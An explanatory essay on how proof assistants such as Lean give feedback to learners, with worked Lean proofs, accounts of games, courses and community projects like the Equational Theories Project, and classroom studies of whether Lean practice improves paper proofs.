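# Proof assistants such as Lean as feedback for people learning alignment theory

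## What a proof assistant checks, and why theorists want the check

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, and it checks each proof step by step against fixed rules. These programs date back to N. G. de Bruijn's Automath in 1968. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux, 2025) dates the first classroom experiment, a logic course built on a system called Mizar, to 1975. The paper distinguishes proof assistants from automatic theorem provers, which take a statement and return a verdict without a human-written proof. With a proof assistant, the human designs the proof, and the program displays what remains to be shown at every point. Lean, which dates from 2013 and is now in its fourth version, is the proof assistant that most current mathematics teaching and community projects use.

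Alignment theory is the part of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study whether an AI system will pursue the aims its designers intend. It produces definitions and theorems about idealised agents, such as conditions under which an agent has no incentive to stop its operators from switching it off.

A student of machine learning can train a model and see whether it works, but a student of alignment theory often has only a written argument and no experiment to run. Students usually test such an argument by giving it to someone more experienced. That person may take weeks to read it, and their verdict is hard to predict. They might call the same proof fine, too terse, or beside the point.

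Mathematicians have met the same shortage of readers in their own young fields. *Human-Machine Collaboration in the Teaching of Proof* (Hanna, Larvor and Yan, 2023) recounts how Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn accused William Thurston in the early 1990s of publishing results without fully worked-out proofs. Thurston replied in part that he was busy writing the lecture notes that others would need before they could referee his work. A machine check can help with this problem, as it did for New Foundations, a system of set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine introduced in 1937. Randall Holmes claimed in 2015 to have proved the system consistent, but the technical details were overwhelming and the question stayed open. *Proof assistants and mathematics education* (2024), a set of lecture slides by the logician Jeremy Avigad, reports that Sky Wilshaw, a master's student at Cambridge, verified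 the proof in Lean in 2024, so nobody had to take a student's word that it was correct.

### From statement to finished proof

Lean runs inside a text editor. The learner types a statement, and a second window displays the goal (what remains to be proved) and the assumptions available for proving it. The learner then types a tactic, a command that carries out one or more steps of the proof, and the goal becomes simpler, splits into several, or disappears. If a tactic does not apply, an error message appears on its line. When no goals remain, the proof is finished, and the version that Hanna and colleagues describe displays a message confirming this.

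Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean ignores any text after a double dash, so the comments can record the goal after each line.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  -- goal at the start:       IsEven (m + n)
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm     -- IsEven (m + n), with ha : m = 2 * a
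  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn     -- IsEven (m + n), with hb : n = 2 * b
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩       -- m + n = 2 * (a + b)
  rw [ha, hb]              -- 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b)
  rw [Nat.mul_add]         -- no goals
```

The first line defines n as even if n = 2k for some natural number k. The theorem then takes two numbers, m and n, and two assumptions, `hm` (m is even) and `hn` (n is even). The `obtain` lines unpack those assumptions, giving the learner a number a with m = 2a and a number b with n = 2b. The goal is unchanged, but the learner can now use these two equations to prove it. The `refine` line contains the idea of the proof. To show that m + n is even, the learner has to produce the number that doubles to it, and proposes a + b. That leaves the equation m + n = 2(a + b) to prove. The first `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces m with 2a and n with 2b. The second applies the distributive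 law, named `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library. The two sides are now identical, so Lean closes the goal.

On paper, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one sentence: m = 2a and n = 2b, so m + n = 2(a + b). Someone who reads the Lean version later can replay it line by line. *Teaching with Computer-Based Proof Assistants* (CMS Notes, 2022) explains, using a similar theorem (m · n is even whenever n is), that Lean shows the state of the proof at whatever line the cursor is on.

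Now suppose the learner believes that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, and reuses the plan. The definition of oddness below comes from *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), lecture notes for a course at MIT.

```lean
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat) (hm : IsOdd m) (hn : IsOdd n) :
    IsOdd (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm     -- IsOdd (m + n), with ha : m = 2 * a + 1
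  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn     -- IsOdd (m + n), with hb : n = 2 * b + 1
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩       -- m + n = 2 * (a + b) + 1
  rw [ha, hb]              -- 2 * a + 1 + (2 * b + 1) = 2 * (a + b) + 1
```

The proof gets stuck here because the left side is 2(a + b) + 2 and the right side is 2(a + b) + 1, so no sound tactic can close the goal. If the learner stops at this point, Lean reports an unsolved goal and rejects the theorem. Using a + b + 1 in place of a + b makes the right side 2(a + b) + 3, which is too large. In a handwritten proof, the learner might have written "similarly, the sum has the form 2k + 1" without checking it.

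The stuck goal is useful because it shows the missing 1, but it doesn't show why the proof is stuck. Hanna and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they write that Lean shows students whether their steps move them toward the final goal, and why. Suppose a learner proving the true theorem about even numbers proposes a + b + 1 as the number that doubles to m + n. Lean accepts that line, because proposing a bad number is a legal move. The learner must then prove 2a + 2b = 2(a + b + 1), which is impossible even though the theorem is true. So a dead end can mean a false claim or just a bad plan, and the learner has to do some mathematics to find out which. For the claim about odd numbers, it is enough to notice that 1 is odd and 1 + 1 is not, and Lean can check a two-line proof of that too.

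Hanna and colleagues are more convincing about autonomy. Lean checks whatever the learner decides to state, while a multiple-choice quiz gives equally instant feedback only on questions a teacher wrote. For an apprentice researcher, whose questions have no answer key, being able to choose what to check probably matters more than speed.

### The kernel, Mathlib and sorry

Lean's users don't have to trust its tactics, some of which are elaborate programs that search for a proof automatically. Every tactic builds a piece of a fully explicit proof, and the kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, does the final check that the assembled proof establishes the statement. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference kernel at roughly 8,000 lines of code. They compare the arrangement to cryptography, where a small trusted checker inspects a certificate produced by an untrusted party. The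 check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a student trying tactics at random or a language model.

The kernel can do this because a formal proof leaves nothing to interpretation. Hanna, Larvor and Yan, in *Using the Proof Assistant Lean in Undergraduate Mathematics Classrooms*, define such a proof in the standard way, as a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by explicit rules that do not depend on the topic. They grant that machine checkers are fallible, but point out that fatigue, confusion and motivated reasoning do not affect them. A mentor reading the fourth draft of a learner's lemma can be affected by all three.

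Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. By Freer and Subramanian's count, it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026. Mathlib has its own definition of evenness and already contains the theorem above. It also has gaps, and ambitious projects regularly have to build missing theory before they can state the result they want to prove.

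The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean treats the statement above it as though it had a proof and compiles the file with a warning. A careless reader can therefore mistake an unproved statement for a proved one, and even the false theorem about odd numbers compiles this way. But `sorry` is also useful for planning a proof. A learner can split an argument into four lemmas, put `sorry` under each, and check that the main theorem follows from them before spending a week on any of them.

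### Valid, faithful, understood

Whether someone can bluff their way past a proof assistant depends on which of three questions one means.

- Is the proof valid? That is, does every step follow by the rules from the definitions and assumptions as written?
- Is the statement faithful? That is, does the formal sentence say what its author meant?
- Does the learner understand the argument?

A proof assistant settles the question about validity but not the other two. On validity, the slogan is about right. A confident tone, the word "clearly" and the author's reputation have no effect on the check. If the kernel accepts a proof that relies on no `sorry` and no extra axioms, the proof establishes the formal statement, barring a bug in the kernel. Holmes treated the questions separately when he described Wilshaw's work, in a passage that Avigad quotes. He was sure that the Lean proof was correct.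 He was also sure that "it proves the right thing", because he had read the statements of the conclusions himself.

The even-number theorem is small enough to show each answer going wrong while the other two stay right.

The first example is an invalid proof of the intended statement. A learner who understands the argument, and could explain it at a whiteboard, types `a * b` in the `refine` line where `a + b` belongs. The goal becomes 2a + 2b = 2(ab), which the distributive law can't prove, so the last line fails with an error. A human reader might well have missed the slip, because people who know what a proof should say tend to read that instead of what is written.

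If the 2 in the definition of `IsEven` is changed to a 3, every tactic in the proof still runs, because none of them mentions the number 2. Lean then accepts a theorem called `even_add_even` that is about multiples of three. The proof is valid and the learner still understands the argument, but the theorem is not faithful to the intended claim. The kernel treats the name `IsEven` only as a label. Freer and Subramanian call this danger specification risk and leave it to the human, since the kernel can't check a definition against what someone meant by it. The mistake is obvious in a one-line definition. It would be far easier to miss in a formal definition of an agent, or of an incentive to avoid shutdown, because such definitions are much longer and people disagree about what they should say.

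A learner can validly prove a faithful statement without understanding the proof. If they state the theorem with Mathlib's own definition of evenness and type `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library for a result that closes the goal, Lean finds one and the proof takes a single line. The learner may never have realized that a + b is the number to propose. *On Lean and teaching*, a set of notes from a 2022 panel of instructors, records Patrick Massot's worry about such an "automatic" proof by a student who understands nothing of it. A milder problem arose in *LeanSide*, where Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and returns the verdict in ordinary language. They had to allow for formally valid proofs that are still unacceptable in a course because they skip an intermediate step that the instructor wants to see.

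Although the check is narrow, learners seem to value it, partly because they know the rules. Avigad taught an introductory course on logic and proof at Carnegie Mellon University for three years, using Lean alongside ordinary written mathematics, and described it in a chapter of Hanna, Reid and de Villiers's *Proof Technology in Mathematics Research and Teaching* (2019). Many of his students said that writing informal proofs was, if anything, harder than writing formal ones. With Lean they at least knew the rules, but they could not predict how a grader would receive their informal proofs.

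That is very close to the complaint of the apprentice waiting on a mentor, but the evidence is weak because the classes were small and Avigad himself calls his data anecdotal. He also made the work easier by giving students templates with the imports and relevant background theorems already in place. Even then, they sometimes couldn't work out from the error messages what they had done wrong. In 2024, Avigad was still asking for research on whether any of this improves the proofs people write on paper.

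Lean's rules are also easier to predict partly because Lean checks less than the grader did. An informal proof, as Avigad says in the same chapter, has to convince another person and help them see why the result is true, and how much detail that takes is a matter of judgement. The grader was judging that as well as validity, while Lean checks only validity.

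## Learning the tool through courses, games and community projects

Many beginners first use Lean in a browser game, then take a course or work through a textbook. Some go on to join a project in which volunteers formalize research mathematics together. Each step adds human feedback to Lean's. Nobody reads a player's proof in the game, a teacher may grade it in a course, and another contributor has to approve it in a community project. The learner's freedom to choose what to prove grows more slowly, which matters for someone learning alignment theory because their own work starts with choosing definitions.

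### Games

In the Natural Number Game, the player proves the basic facts of arithmetic from almost nothing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, wrote the original with Mohammad Pedramfar and later created the Lean 4 version with Eugster. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) counts 79 levels in nine "worlds", on topics such as addition, multiplication, powers and inequalities. Each level is a statement to prove. The player starts with very few tactics, gains more along the way, and can reuse theorems from earlier levels.

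In an early level, the player must prove that 0 + n = n. The player has two facts about addition: a + 0 = a (`add_zero`) and a + succ d = succ (a + d) (`add_succ`), where succ d is the number after d. Neither covers 0 + n, so the proof needs induction. The player proves the claim for 0, then proves that if it holds for some d, it also holds for the next number.

```lean
-- to prove: 0 + n = n
induction n with d hd
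-- first goal: 0 + 0 = 0
rw [add_zero]     -- 0 = 0
rfl               -- first goal closed
-- second goal: 0 + succ d = succ d, with hd : 0 + d = d
rw [add_succ]     -- succ (0 + d) = succ d
rw [hd]           -- succ d = succ d
rfl               -- no goals
```

The tactic `rfl` closes a goal whose two sides are identical. Ordinary Lean tries `rfl` automatically after every `rw`, which is why the proof about even numbers could end with a `rw` line. On the Natural Number Game website, Buzzard explains that he disabled this in the game because he felt it confused beginners. He also changed the induction tactic so that the player sees `0` where Lean might otherwise display `mynat.zero`.

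Small choices like these affect whether a beginner can read the feedback. Massot (2019) tried the first two levels of an early version of the game and posted his reactions in *natural number game*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. He complained that the line numbers meant nothing to a player and that the information about `refl`, the older spelling of `rfl`, was distracting.

The game doesn't take long. In *Thanks Kevin*, a player posting as joaogui1 (2022) describes starting late one evening and going back the next morning to finish. Buzzard replied by inviting them to help with the Lean 4 version. This player may not be typical, but *The Natural Number Game* (Buzzard, 2020) also describes plans for a single afternoon session built around the game. Buzzard wanted participants to leave understanding `refl`, `rw` and `induction`, and aware of six other tactics.

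Much of the game's difficulty comes from restricting which tactics the player can use. In ordinary Lean, `simp`, a tactic that simplifies a goal using facts from the library, proves 0 + n = n in one word. The player never has to decide what to prove or how to define it, so finishing the game isn't evidence that they can state a theorem of their own.

Later games apply the format to other subjects. In the Lean 4 Logic Game, each level can be solved with only the tools introduced so far. The game is meant more for programmers than for mathematicians, so players mostly write explicit proof terms, which tactics would otherwise build for them.

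### Courses

Teachers who use Lean have different aims. In *How to prove it in Lean*, Kfoury (2023), who was planning a discrete mathematics course at Boston University, asked other teachers whether proof assistants promote rigour or make it harder for students to communicate in ordinary mathematical prose. Buzzard answered that his course taught students to use Lean, and that he wasn't really concerned with whether it made them better at mathematics.

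Buzzard also runs the Xena Project, through which he encourages undergraduates to formalize the mathematics in their degree. He began by trying to show that Lean could handle the whole undergraduate syllabus in pure mathematics. This work is closer to research than playing a game level is, because students have to turn a textbook argument into a formal one themselves. *Accepted proofs* (2023) reports that Buzzard was unsure how much of the proofs the students understood, but thought "perhaps they understood other things that are at least as valuable".

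Heather Macbeth created the course *The Mechanics of Proof* to teach first-year students at Fordham University how to prove things. According to Tran Minh and colleagues, the course gives each statement a proof in ordinary language and then one in Lean 4. Students start with proofs by calculation and work up through logic, induction and number theory to functions, sets and relations.

Ordinary Lean is awkward for such a course because its steps are often too small or too large. The proof about even numbers cited the distributive law by name, which few students would do on paper. A stronger tactic might finish the whole exercise and leave the student nothing to think about. Macbeth therefore wrote her own dialect of Lean, in which each tactic automates what she wanted students to treat as "one chunk of reasoning". She told Kfoury that this took "a ton of effort" and that she didn't think anyone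 could teach early undergraduates this way with off-the-shelf Lean.

Patrick Massot, who has taught a similar course in France, also changed the language by creating Verbose Lean, which uses a controlled natural language, a fixed set of phrases that read like a textbook proof. A student writes "Fix ε > 0" instead of using Lean's usual `intro` tactic. Massot also supplies a small library of tactics suited to undergraduate proofs, according to *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026). Matthew Ballard, who has twice taught introductory proof with Lean, called Massot's tactics the future for education but still expects students to face an extra learning curve.

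A more recent course borrows directly from the games. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), Alex Kontorovich describes an experiment he was then running, an undergraduate real analysis course taught as a video game. He stresses that Lean always displays the assumptions and goal, which he calls the "game board", whereas no lecturer would write them out after every line of a proof. He also argues for simpler, more concrete definitions than Mathlib's, much as students learn Riemann integration before Lebesgue integration. Students who go on to use Mathlib will then have to learn its definitions.

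Instructors differ widely in how much a Lean proof counts towards a grade. CMS Notes asked nine of them about this in 2022. One gave 5 of 35 class periods and five homework assignments to Lean but left it out of the exams. Another set one extra-credit Lean problem per assignment, which students could substitute for any other problem. A third, whose 50 first-year students were all double majors in mathematics and computer science, examined them on proofs both in Lean and on paper.

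Testing both seems wise, because students can get good grades without learning much. One of the nine teachers said weak students got nothing out of the course even when their grades were decent. Another found it hard to tell trouble with Lean from trouble with the mathematics, and thought the main barriers were installing Lean and misreading its display. All nine planned to continue, though teachers who had given up on Lean would not have been in the group.

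Writing a proof in Lean as well as in prose can expose a gap that is easy to miss in the prose. *Teaching with Proof Assistants* (Avigad, 2021) reproduces a student's answer to an exercise about an equivalence relation ≡, where [a] means the set of all c with c ≡ a. The student had to show that if [a] = [b], then a ≡ b. They observed that everything equivalent to a is also equivalent to b, then used transitivity to conclude a ≡ b from a ≡ c and c ≡ b. But they never said what c was. Lean would have made them name one, and the obvious choice is a itself. Since a ≡ a, a belongs to [a] and therefore to [b], which means a ≡ b without any need for transitivity.

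Avigad hopes that this kind of practice makes students' ordinary writing more precise. Ballard would add plenty of exercises in which students translate an argument between written, spoken and Lean form. He thinks being able to do this faithfully is a good sign of comprehension. An apprentice without a course can do the same exercises, but they will need a person to read the written version.

### A newcomer's contribution

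In a community project, the proof becomes part of something other people will use. Terence Tao launched one of the largest, the Equational Theories Project, in September 2024. The project is about magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements, with nothing else assumed about the operation. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors took the 4,694 simplest equations about such an operation, including the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and asked which of them imply which others.

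That made 22,028,942 questions. By April 2025 the contributors had answered them all, with Lean proofs for a core set of results from which the rest follow. More than fifty people took part, and many didn't know one another, so they couldn't rely on reputation to decide whose proofs to trust.

Such projects usually start from a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that splits a long proof into small lemmas and links each one to its Lean version. Software by Massot and others turns the blueprint into a coloured graph that shows how the parts depend on each other and which are finished. A newcomer can use the graph to find a lemma that is ready to prove. The Equational Theories Project couldn't start this way because nobody knew the proofs in advance. Its contributors wrote the blueprint as they went, to record their methods and plan the harder arguments.

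Suppose a newcomer to the Equational Theories Project wants to prove one of the easy implications, that if x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z, then x ◇ y = z ◇ w for all x, y, z and w. They suggest it on the chat forum, and one of the project's maintainers turns it into a task. Under the project's contribution guide, the newcomer then posts "claim" below the task, and the system assigns it to them if nobody else has it. They can hold only one task at a time and can release it by posting "disclaim". In an earlier project, which formalized a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in combinatorics, Tao tracked every claim by hand.

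Without the project's own shorthand, the newcomer's proof might look like this.

```lean
class Magma (α : Type) where
  op : α → α → α
infix:65 " ◇ " => Magma.op

theorem constant_law (M : Type) [Magma M]
    (h : ∀ x y z : M, x ◇ x = y ◇ z) :
    ∀ x y z w : M, x ◇ y = z ◇ w := by
  intro x y z w       -- x ◇ y = z ◇ w
  rw [← h x x y]      -- x ◇ x = z ◇ w
  exact h x z w       -- no goals
```

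The first three lines define a magma and its symbol. The assumption `h` is that x ◇ x equals every product, so it equals both x ◇ y and z ◇ w. The `rw` line uses `h` from right to left to replace x ◇ y with x ◇ x, and `exact` supplies the remaining fact, x ◇ x = z ◇ w.

The newcomer submits the file as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code. A server automatically compiles the project and runs further checks on the proofs, while reviewers read the file. If the checks pass and the reviewers approve, the proof is added. The wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. In an exchange between two contributors, Srinivas and Monticone (2024), Monticone reported 450 pull requests in three weeks.

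Few of the project's results came from hand-written proofs like this one. Automated provers and computer searches settled most of the questions, while people worked on the methods behind them and on the difficult cases. The hardest was showing that one particular equation does not imply another. This took several months, and the final Lean proof had just over 4,000 lines, written by multiple contributors.

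A newcomer can still get far. Marco Petracci wrote his master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project*, and became a co-author of the project's paper. But his two supervisors are also co-authors, so he had ready access to mentors that most volunteers lack.

### What reviewers correct

The server can check whether a newcomer's proof is valid, but not whether the definitions were a good choice. Bolan and colleagues defined their own class instead of using Mathlib's existing one for sets with a multiplication, because some of their examples needed a second operation on a set that already had one. Lean would have accepted either. They also developed a theory of free magmas before realizing that Mathlib already had the concept, and by then they thought switching would be too much work. They suggest that choices like this can get accepted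 when a project has too few maintainers early on.

Sometimes the definition is wrong. In *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026) formalized a famously difficult result about Fourier series, using a blueprint of 179 lemmas. Part of the proof divides a space into "cubes", each with a number called its scale that roughly records its size. The blueprint at first treated a cube's scale as determined by its points. But in a space with gaps, cubes of different scales can contain exactly the same points. Georges Gonthier, who made a small contribution to the project, spotted the mistake, and the team made the scale part of the definition of a cube.

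Contributors also found lemmas that needed stronger assumptions. They could usually fix these themselves by adding a hypothesis or changing a constant, but some repairs required someone who understood the whole proof. For example, one lemma relied on two cubes overlapping, which its assumptions didn't guarantee. An extra assumption fixed the lemma, but it also had to hold where the rest of the proof used the lemma. Newcomers can see from Lean that they are stuck, but they may not know enough to choose a repair that suits the larger proof.

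The blueprint is designed so that newcomers don't need that knowledge for most tasks. In a post that the blogger John D. Cook quotes, Tao remarks on how much "decoupling" this allows, since people can prove a lemma without understanding how the whole proof fits together. That opens the project to beginners, but someone can contribute a dozen lemmas and still have little idea why the theorem is true.

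Reviewers care about generality too, because other people will want to reuse the result. Becker and colleagues first formalized a standard theorem of analysis, real interpolation, in about 5,000 lines, and later changed about 2,000 of those lines to make the theorem more general. For material that only their project needed, they relaxed the style rules so more people could take part.

The `simp` tactic uses whichever lemmas the library currently marks for simplification, so a library update can change its result and break the steps that follow. Reviewers on the Equational Theories Project therefore wanted `simp only`, with an explicit list of lemmas, wherever more steps followed.

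Learners can study this kind of feedback before they submit anything. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* invites everyone to look through the queue of proposed changes and review those within their expertise.

### AI-written formalization in 2026

A lemma with a precise statement and a detailed written proof is a good first task for a volunteer, and it also suits an AI system. People wrote the vast majority of the code for Carleson's theorem, about 35,600 lines, and finished in July 2025 after roughly a year of public work. The timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, has an entry a year later for a 1.2-million-line proof about a geometry problem of Paul Erdős, which people produced together with AI. Length is a poor measure of quality, but no group of volunteers could write at that pace.

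The same timeline gives July 2026 as the launch date of Tau Ceti, a library of Lean mathematics in which AI systems write all the code. People write the roadmaps of what to formalize and the rubrics that other AI systems use to review the code. The rubrics include checks for vacuous statements and for definitions that don't capture what their author meant. People can report errors, but an AI system fixes them.

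Tau Ceti therefore doesn't offer newcomers the usual first job of proving a small lemma that someone else has stated. The human work is mainly high-level design, for which the organisers want deep expertise in each subject. They say the project isn't particularly relevant to people who mainly want to learn to use Lean. They also expect contributors to pay for generating their code.

Tau Ceti could also formalize a well-known result before a student working on it has finished. Its organisers won't hold back on foundational mathematics, meaning roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know about. They make an exception for student projects and promise to delete their own material if necessary, as long as the student doesn't claim an area as broad as "differential geometry". They are happy to leave recent research to anyone who registers a credible plan, which is encouraging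 for a student with a new result in alignment theory.

If other projects follow Tau Ceti, newcomers will probably spend less time proving lemmas and more time reading definitions, writing plans and checking what an AI system has produced. That is a harder place to start, because someone who has never struggled with a definition will find it difficult to spot a bad one. But proving a lemma is still good practice even if a machine could do it in seconds, just as the levels of the Natural Number Game are good practice even though they all have known solutions.

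### Choosing a route

An apprentice can find out whether Lean suits them by playing the Natural Number Game for a day or two. It runs in a browser and needs little mathematics beyond school level. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) recommends the Lean playground, which also needs no installation, for trying out ordinary Lean. It warns that people who are uncomfortable with programming will face significant barriers. Learners will also need some grasp of dependent type theory, Lean's underlying logic, though not a deep one.

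A course like Macbeth's suits someone who mainly wants to write better proofs. It takes a term of regular work, and they should also get a person to read the proofs they write on paper. Someone who already writes proofs well and wants to formalize their own results can go straight to a textbook. Of the two that Avigad compares, *Mathematics in Lean* gets to Mathlib and interesting mathematics as quickly as possible, while *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains the system from the bottom up but doesn't reach substantial formalization. A community project suits someone who knows the basics and wants experienced people to criticise their Lean code. Contributing a single lemma may be a modest commitment, but it helps to know some of the project's subject.

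Most of these routes give little practice in deciding what to prove. The game provides the statements. In the Carleson project, one organiser formalized most of the statements before the volunteers arrived. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) describes a project whose organisers settled the key definitions early so that everyone's code would fit together. Yet *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* points out that for some exercises, finding a version that can be formalized is a large part of the conceptual work.

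Tran Minh and colleagues describe Edukera, a point-and-click teaching tool that offers some practice in writing formal statements. In 200 of its 900 exercises, the student translates a sentence such as "Someone read all books by Victor Hugo" into logic. People can agree on the right translation of that sentence, but definitions in alignment theory are more contentious. An apprentice should therefore start writing small definitions and statements of their own soon after the game, and ask a mentor to read them before working on the proofs.

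## What classroom studies show about proofs on paper

Even an apprentice who uses Lean every day will explain most of their ideas in ordinary mathematical prose, first to a mentor and later in papers. So it matters whether practice with a proof assistant improves the proofs people write without one, an effect researchers call transfer. Without transfer, Lean can still check a finished argument, but there is less reason to practise with it.

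Several small studies have compared the paper proofs of students who used a proof assistant with those of students who didn't. Students who used one tend to set out their proofs more explicitly. It is much less clear whether they also get more proofs right, mainly because almost all of them had chosen to use the tool.

### How students set out their proofs

*Learning about Proof with the Theorem Prover LEAN* (Thoma and Iannone, 2021) reports on a first-year module for which Buzzard ran optional Lean workshops one evening a week. Towards the end of term, Thoma interviewed 37 students and asked them to prove some statements on paper. Thoma and Iannone analysed 36 attempts at one of these proofs, seven by students who went to the workshops regularly and 29 by students who had never gone or had soon stopped.

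The task used definitions unfamiliar to the students. A number n is perfect if its divisors, including n itself, add up to 2n, and abundant if they add up to more than 2n. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The students had to decide whether kn is abundant whenever n is perfect and k is a natural number, and prove it if they thought so.

The claim is false for k = 1, because then kn is n. Thoma asked students who noticed this to prove it for k > 1, which takes only a short argument. The divisors of n add up to 2n, so multiplying each by k gives divisors of kn that add up to 2kn. These are all at least k, so they don't include 1, which also divides kn. The divisors of kn therefore add up to at least 2kn + 1. With n = 6 and k = 2, the multiplied divisors are 2, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 24, and adding 1 makes the total greater than 2 × 12.

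Thoma and Iannone scored the proofs, then compared those with the same score to find differences in style between equally successful students. They found that Lean users wrote more precisely, in full sentences, and said which set each object belonged to. Lean users also tended to break the proof into subgoals. One of them, called Leonardo in the paper, divided his proof into lemmas and treated k = 1 as a separate case. Nathan, who got the same top score without Lean, tried examples first and then wrote a correct proof with no marked subgoals. He left out k = 1 without saying that the claim fails there. Nataly, who also hadn't used Lean, wrote the main part of her valid proof as a string of equalities and inequalities with no words.

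Both habits resemble what Lean requires, since every variable in Lean has a type and the display lists the subgoals, so it is plausible that students carried them over from Lean to paper. However, Thoma did most of the detailed coding of the proofs herself after asking the same students about their use of Lean, so she presumably knew whose proof she was reading. The workshop students also worked on proofs together, which is another good way to learn to write for a reader.

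Waterproof is a teaching tool whose designers wanted this kind of transfer. *Waterproof* (Wemmenhove, Arends and colleagues, 2022) describes how they adapted Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq, so that students could write proofs in set phrases close to those of a handwritten proof. Massot's Verbose Lean works in a similar way. The Waterproof team used their tool in an analysis course at Eindhoven University of Technology and saw students adopt its phrases in their handwritten proofs, where the explicit wording made the logic clearer.

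The tool's faults seem to carry over to paper too. *Waterproof Editor* (2026) summarises a later comparison in which Waterproof users introduced variables and announced their goals more often than other students, but were also more likely to forget to check that a value lay in the required domain, such as the positive numbers. The developers traced this to a particular aspect of Waterproof and have since improved it. The bad habit is better evidence of transfer than the good ones, because careful students might well be more likely to use Waterproof, but that wouldn't explain why they were careless about domains.

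*The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of Waterproof so far. It compared classes with and without Waterproof in a course at Utrecht University. The course had 199 students in seven parallel classes, and 80 of them agreed to take part. Two of the researchers, Otte and Johan Commelin, each taught a class in which using Waterproof was optional. Of the 34 participants in these two classes, 16 completed at least five Waterproof exercises, and the researchers call them active users. The 46 participants in the other five classes, which did not have Waterproof, formed the control group.

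In the second week, all the classes took a quiz on paper. The students had to prove a statement about two properties, p and q, that a real number may or may not have. It says that for every real number x, if

p(x) ⇒ ((¬q(x) ⇒ q(3)) ∨ q(14))

then either p(x) is false or some real number y has property q. Here ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

If p(x) is false, there is nothing more to prove. If p(x) is true, the student has to find a y that works. If q(14) is true, y = 14 works. Otherwise, y = x works if q(x) is true. If q(x) is false, the assumption implies that q(3) is true, so y = 3 works.

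The researchers labelled each line of the students' proofs with the logical step it performed. Their model solution handles the q(14) case as follows, with the labels put into plain words.

| Line of the proof | Label |
|---|---|
| Either q(14) or (¬q(x) ⇒ q(3)). | splits into cases |
| Case q(14). | announces a case |
| It suffices to show ∃y ∈ ℝ, q(y). | picks which half of the "or" to prove |
| Choose y := 14. | gives a witness |
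| Indeed, 14 ∈ ℝ. | checks the domain |
| We conclude that q(14). | states a conclusion |

A witness is a specific object that shows something exists, like the number a + b in the earlier proof about even numbers. Many students would write only "if q(14), we are done" for this case, and a grader might accept it. The next table compares the average number of times students in each group wrote four of these steps with the number in the whole model solution.

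| Step | Model solution | Active users | Inactive students | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a witness | 3 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Splits into cases | 3 | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Announces a case | 6 | 4.31 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| States a conclusion | 4 | 1.62 | 2.06 | 2.20 |

Otte and colleagues conclude that active users wrote more explicit proofs. The others more often stated a conclusion without the steps leading to it. Waterproof requires students to announce each case, so one would expect this difference if the practice had carried over. Active users also checked domains more often than the control group (0.94 times against 0.57), which is consistent with the developers having fixed the earlier fault.

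The inactive students had the same teachers as the active users, but their counts were close to the control group's, which suggests that the teaching alone didn't produce the difference. A bigger problem is that the counts also depend on how far a student got. Someone who deals with q(14) and then gives up supplies one witness, however explicit their writing is. The researchers point out that the active users' grades weren't significantly higher, but with 16 active users the study could easily have missed a real difference. Comparing proofs with equal scores, as Thoma and Iannone did, would have helped.

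Otte and colleagues also noticed Waterproof's style in some of the final exams. One active user wrote a proof in Dutch that closely followed the English tool's pattern, even checking that a chosen element belonged to the right set. The researchers argue that this is more than imitation because the student had applied the method in another language. They may be right, but a student can also translate a template, and the researchers picked this proof as one of the clearest examples.

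### Whether more of the proofs are correct

A third group of researchers, Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara, looked mainly at marks. *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025) reports their pilot study with first-year students at the University of Zurich. Bottoni held weekly 45-minute sessions for eleven weeks on doing the course's exercises in Lean. The researchers then interviewed the five students who had stayed to the end and four who hadn't used Lean, and compared exam scores across the course.

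The table gives the correctness results from all three studies. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one found if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Study and measure | Users | Others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoma and Iannone, valid proof in the abundant numbers task | 6 of 7 | 7 of 29 | no test reported |
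| Thoma and Iannone, final exam | 18 students | 139 students | users did better, p = 0.002 |
| Bottoni and colleagues, interview score out of 48 | 28.8 (5 students) | 24 (4 students) | p = 0.49 |
| Bottoni and colleagues, exam score out of 60 | 46 (5 students) | 34.9 (52 students) | p = 0.006 |
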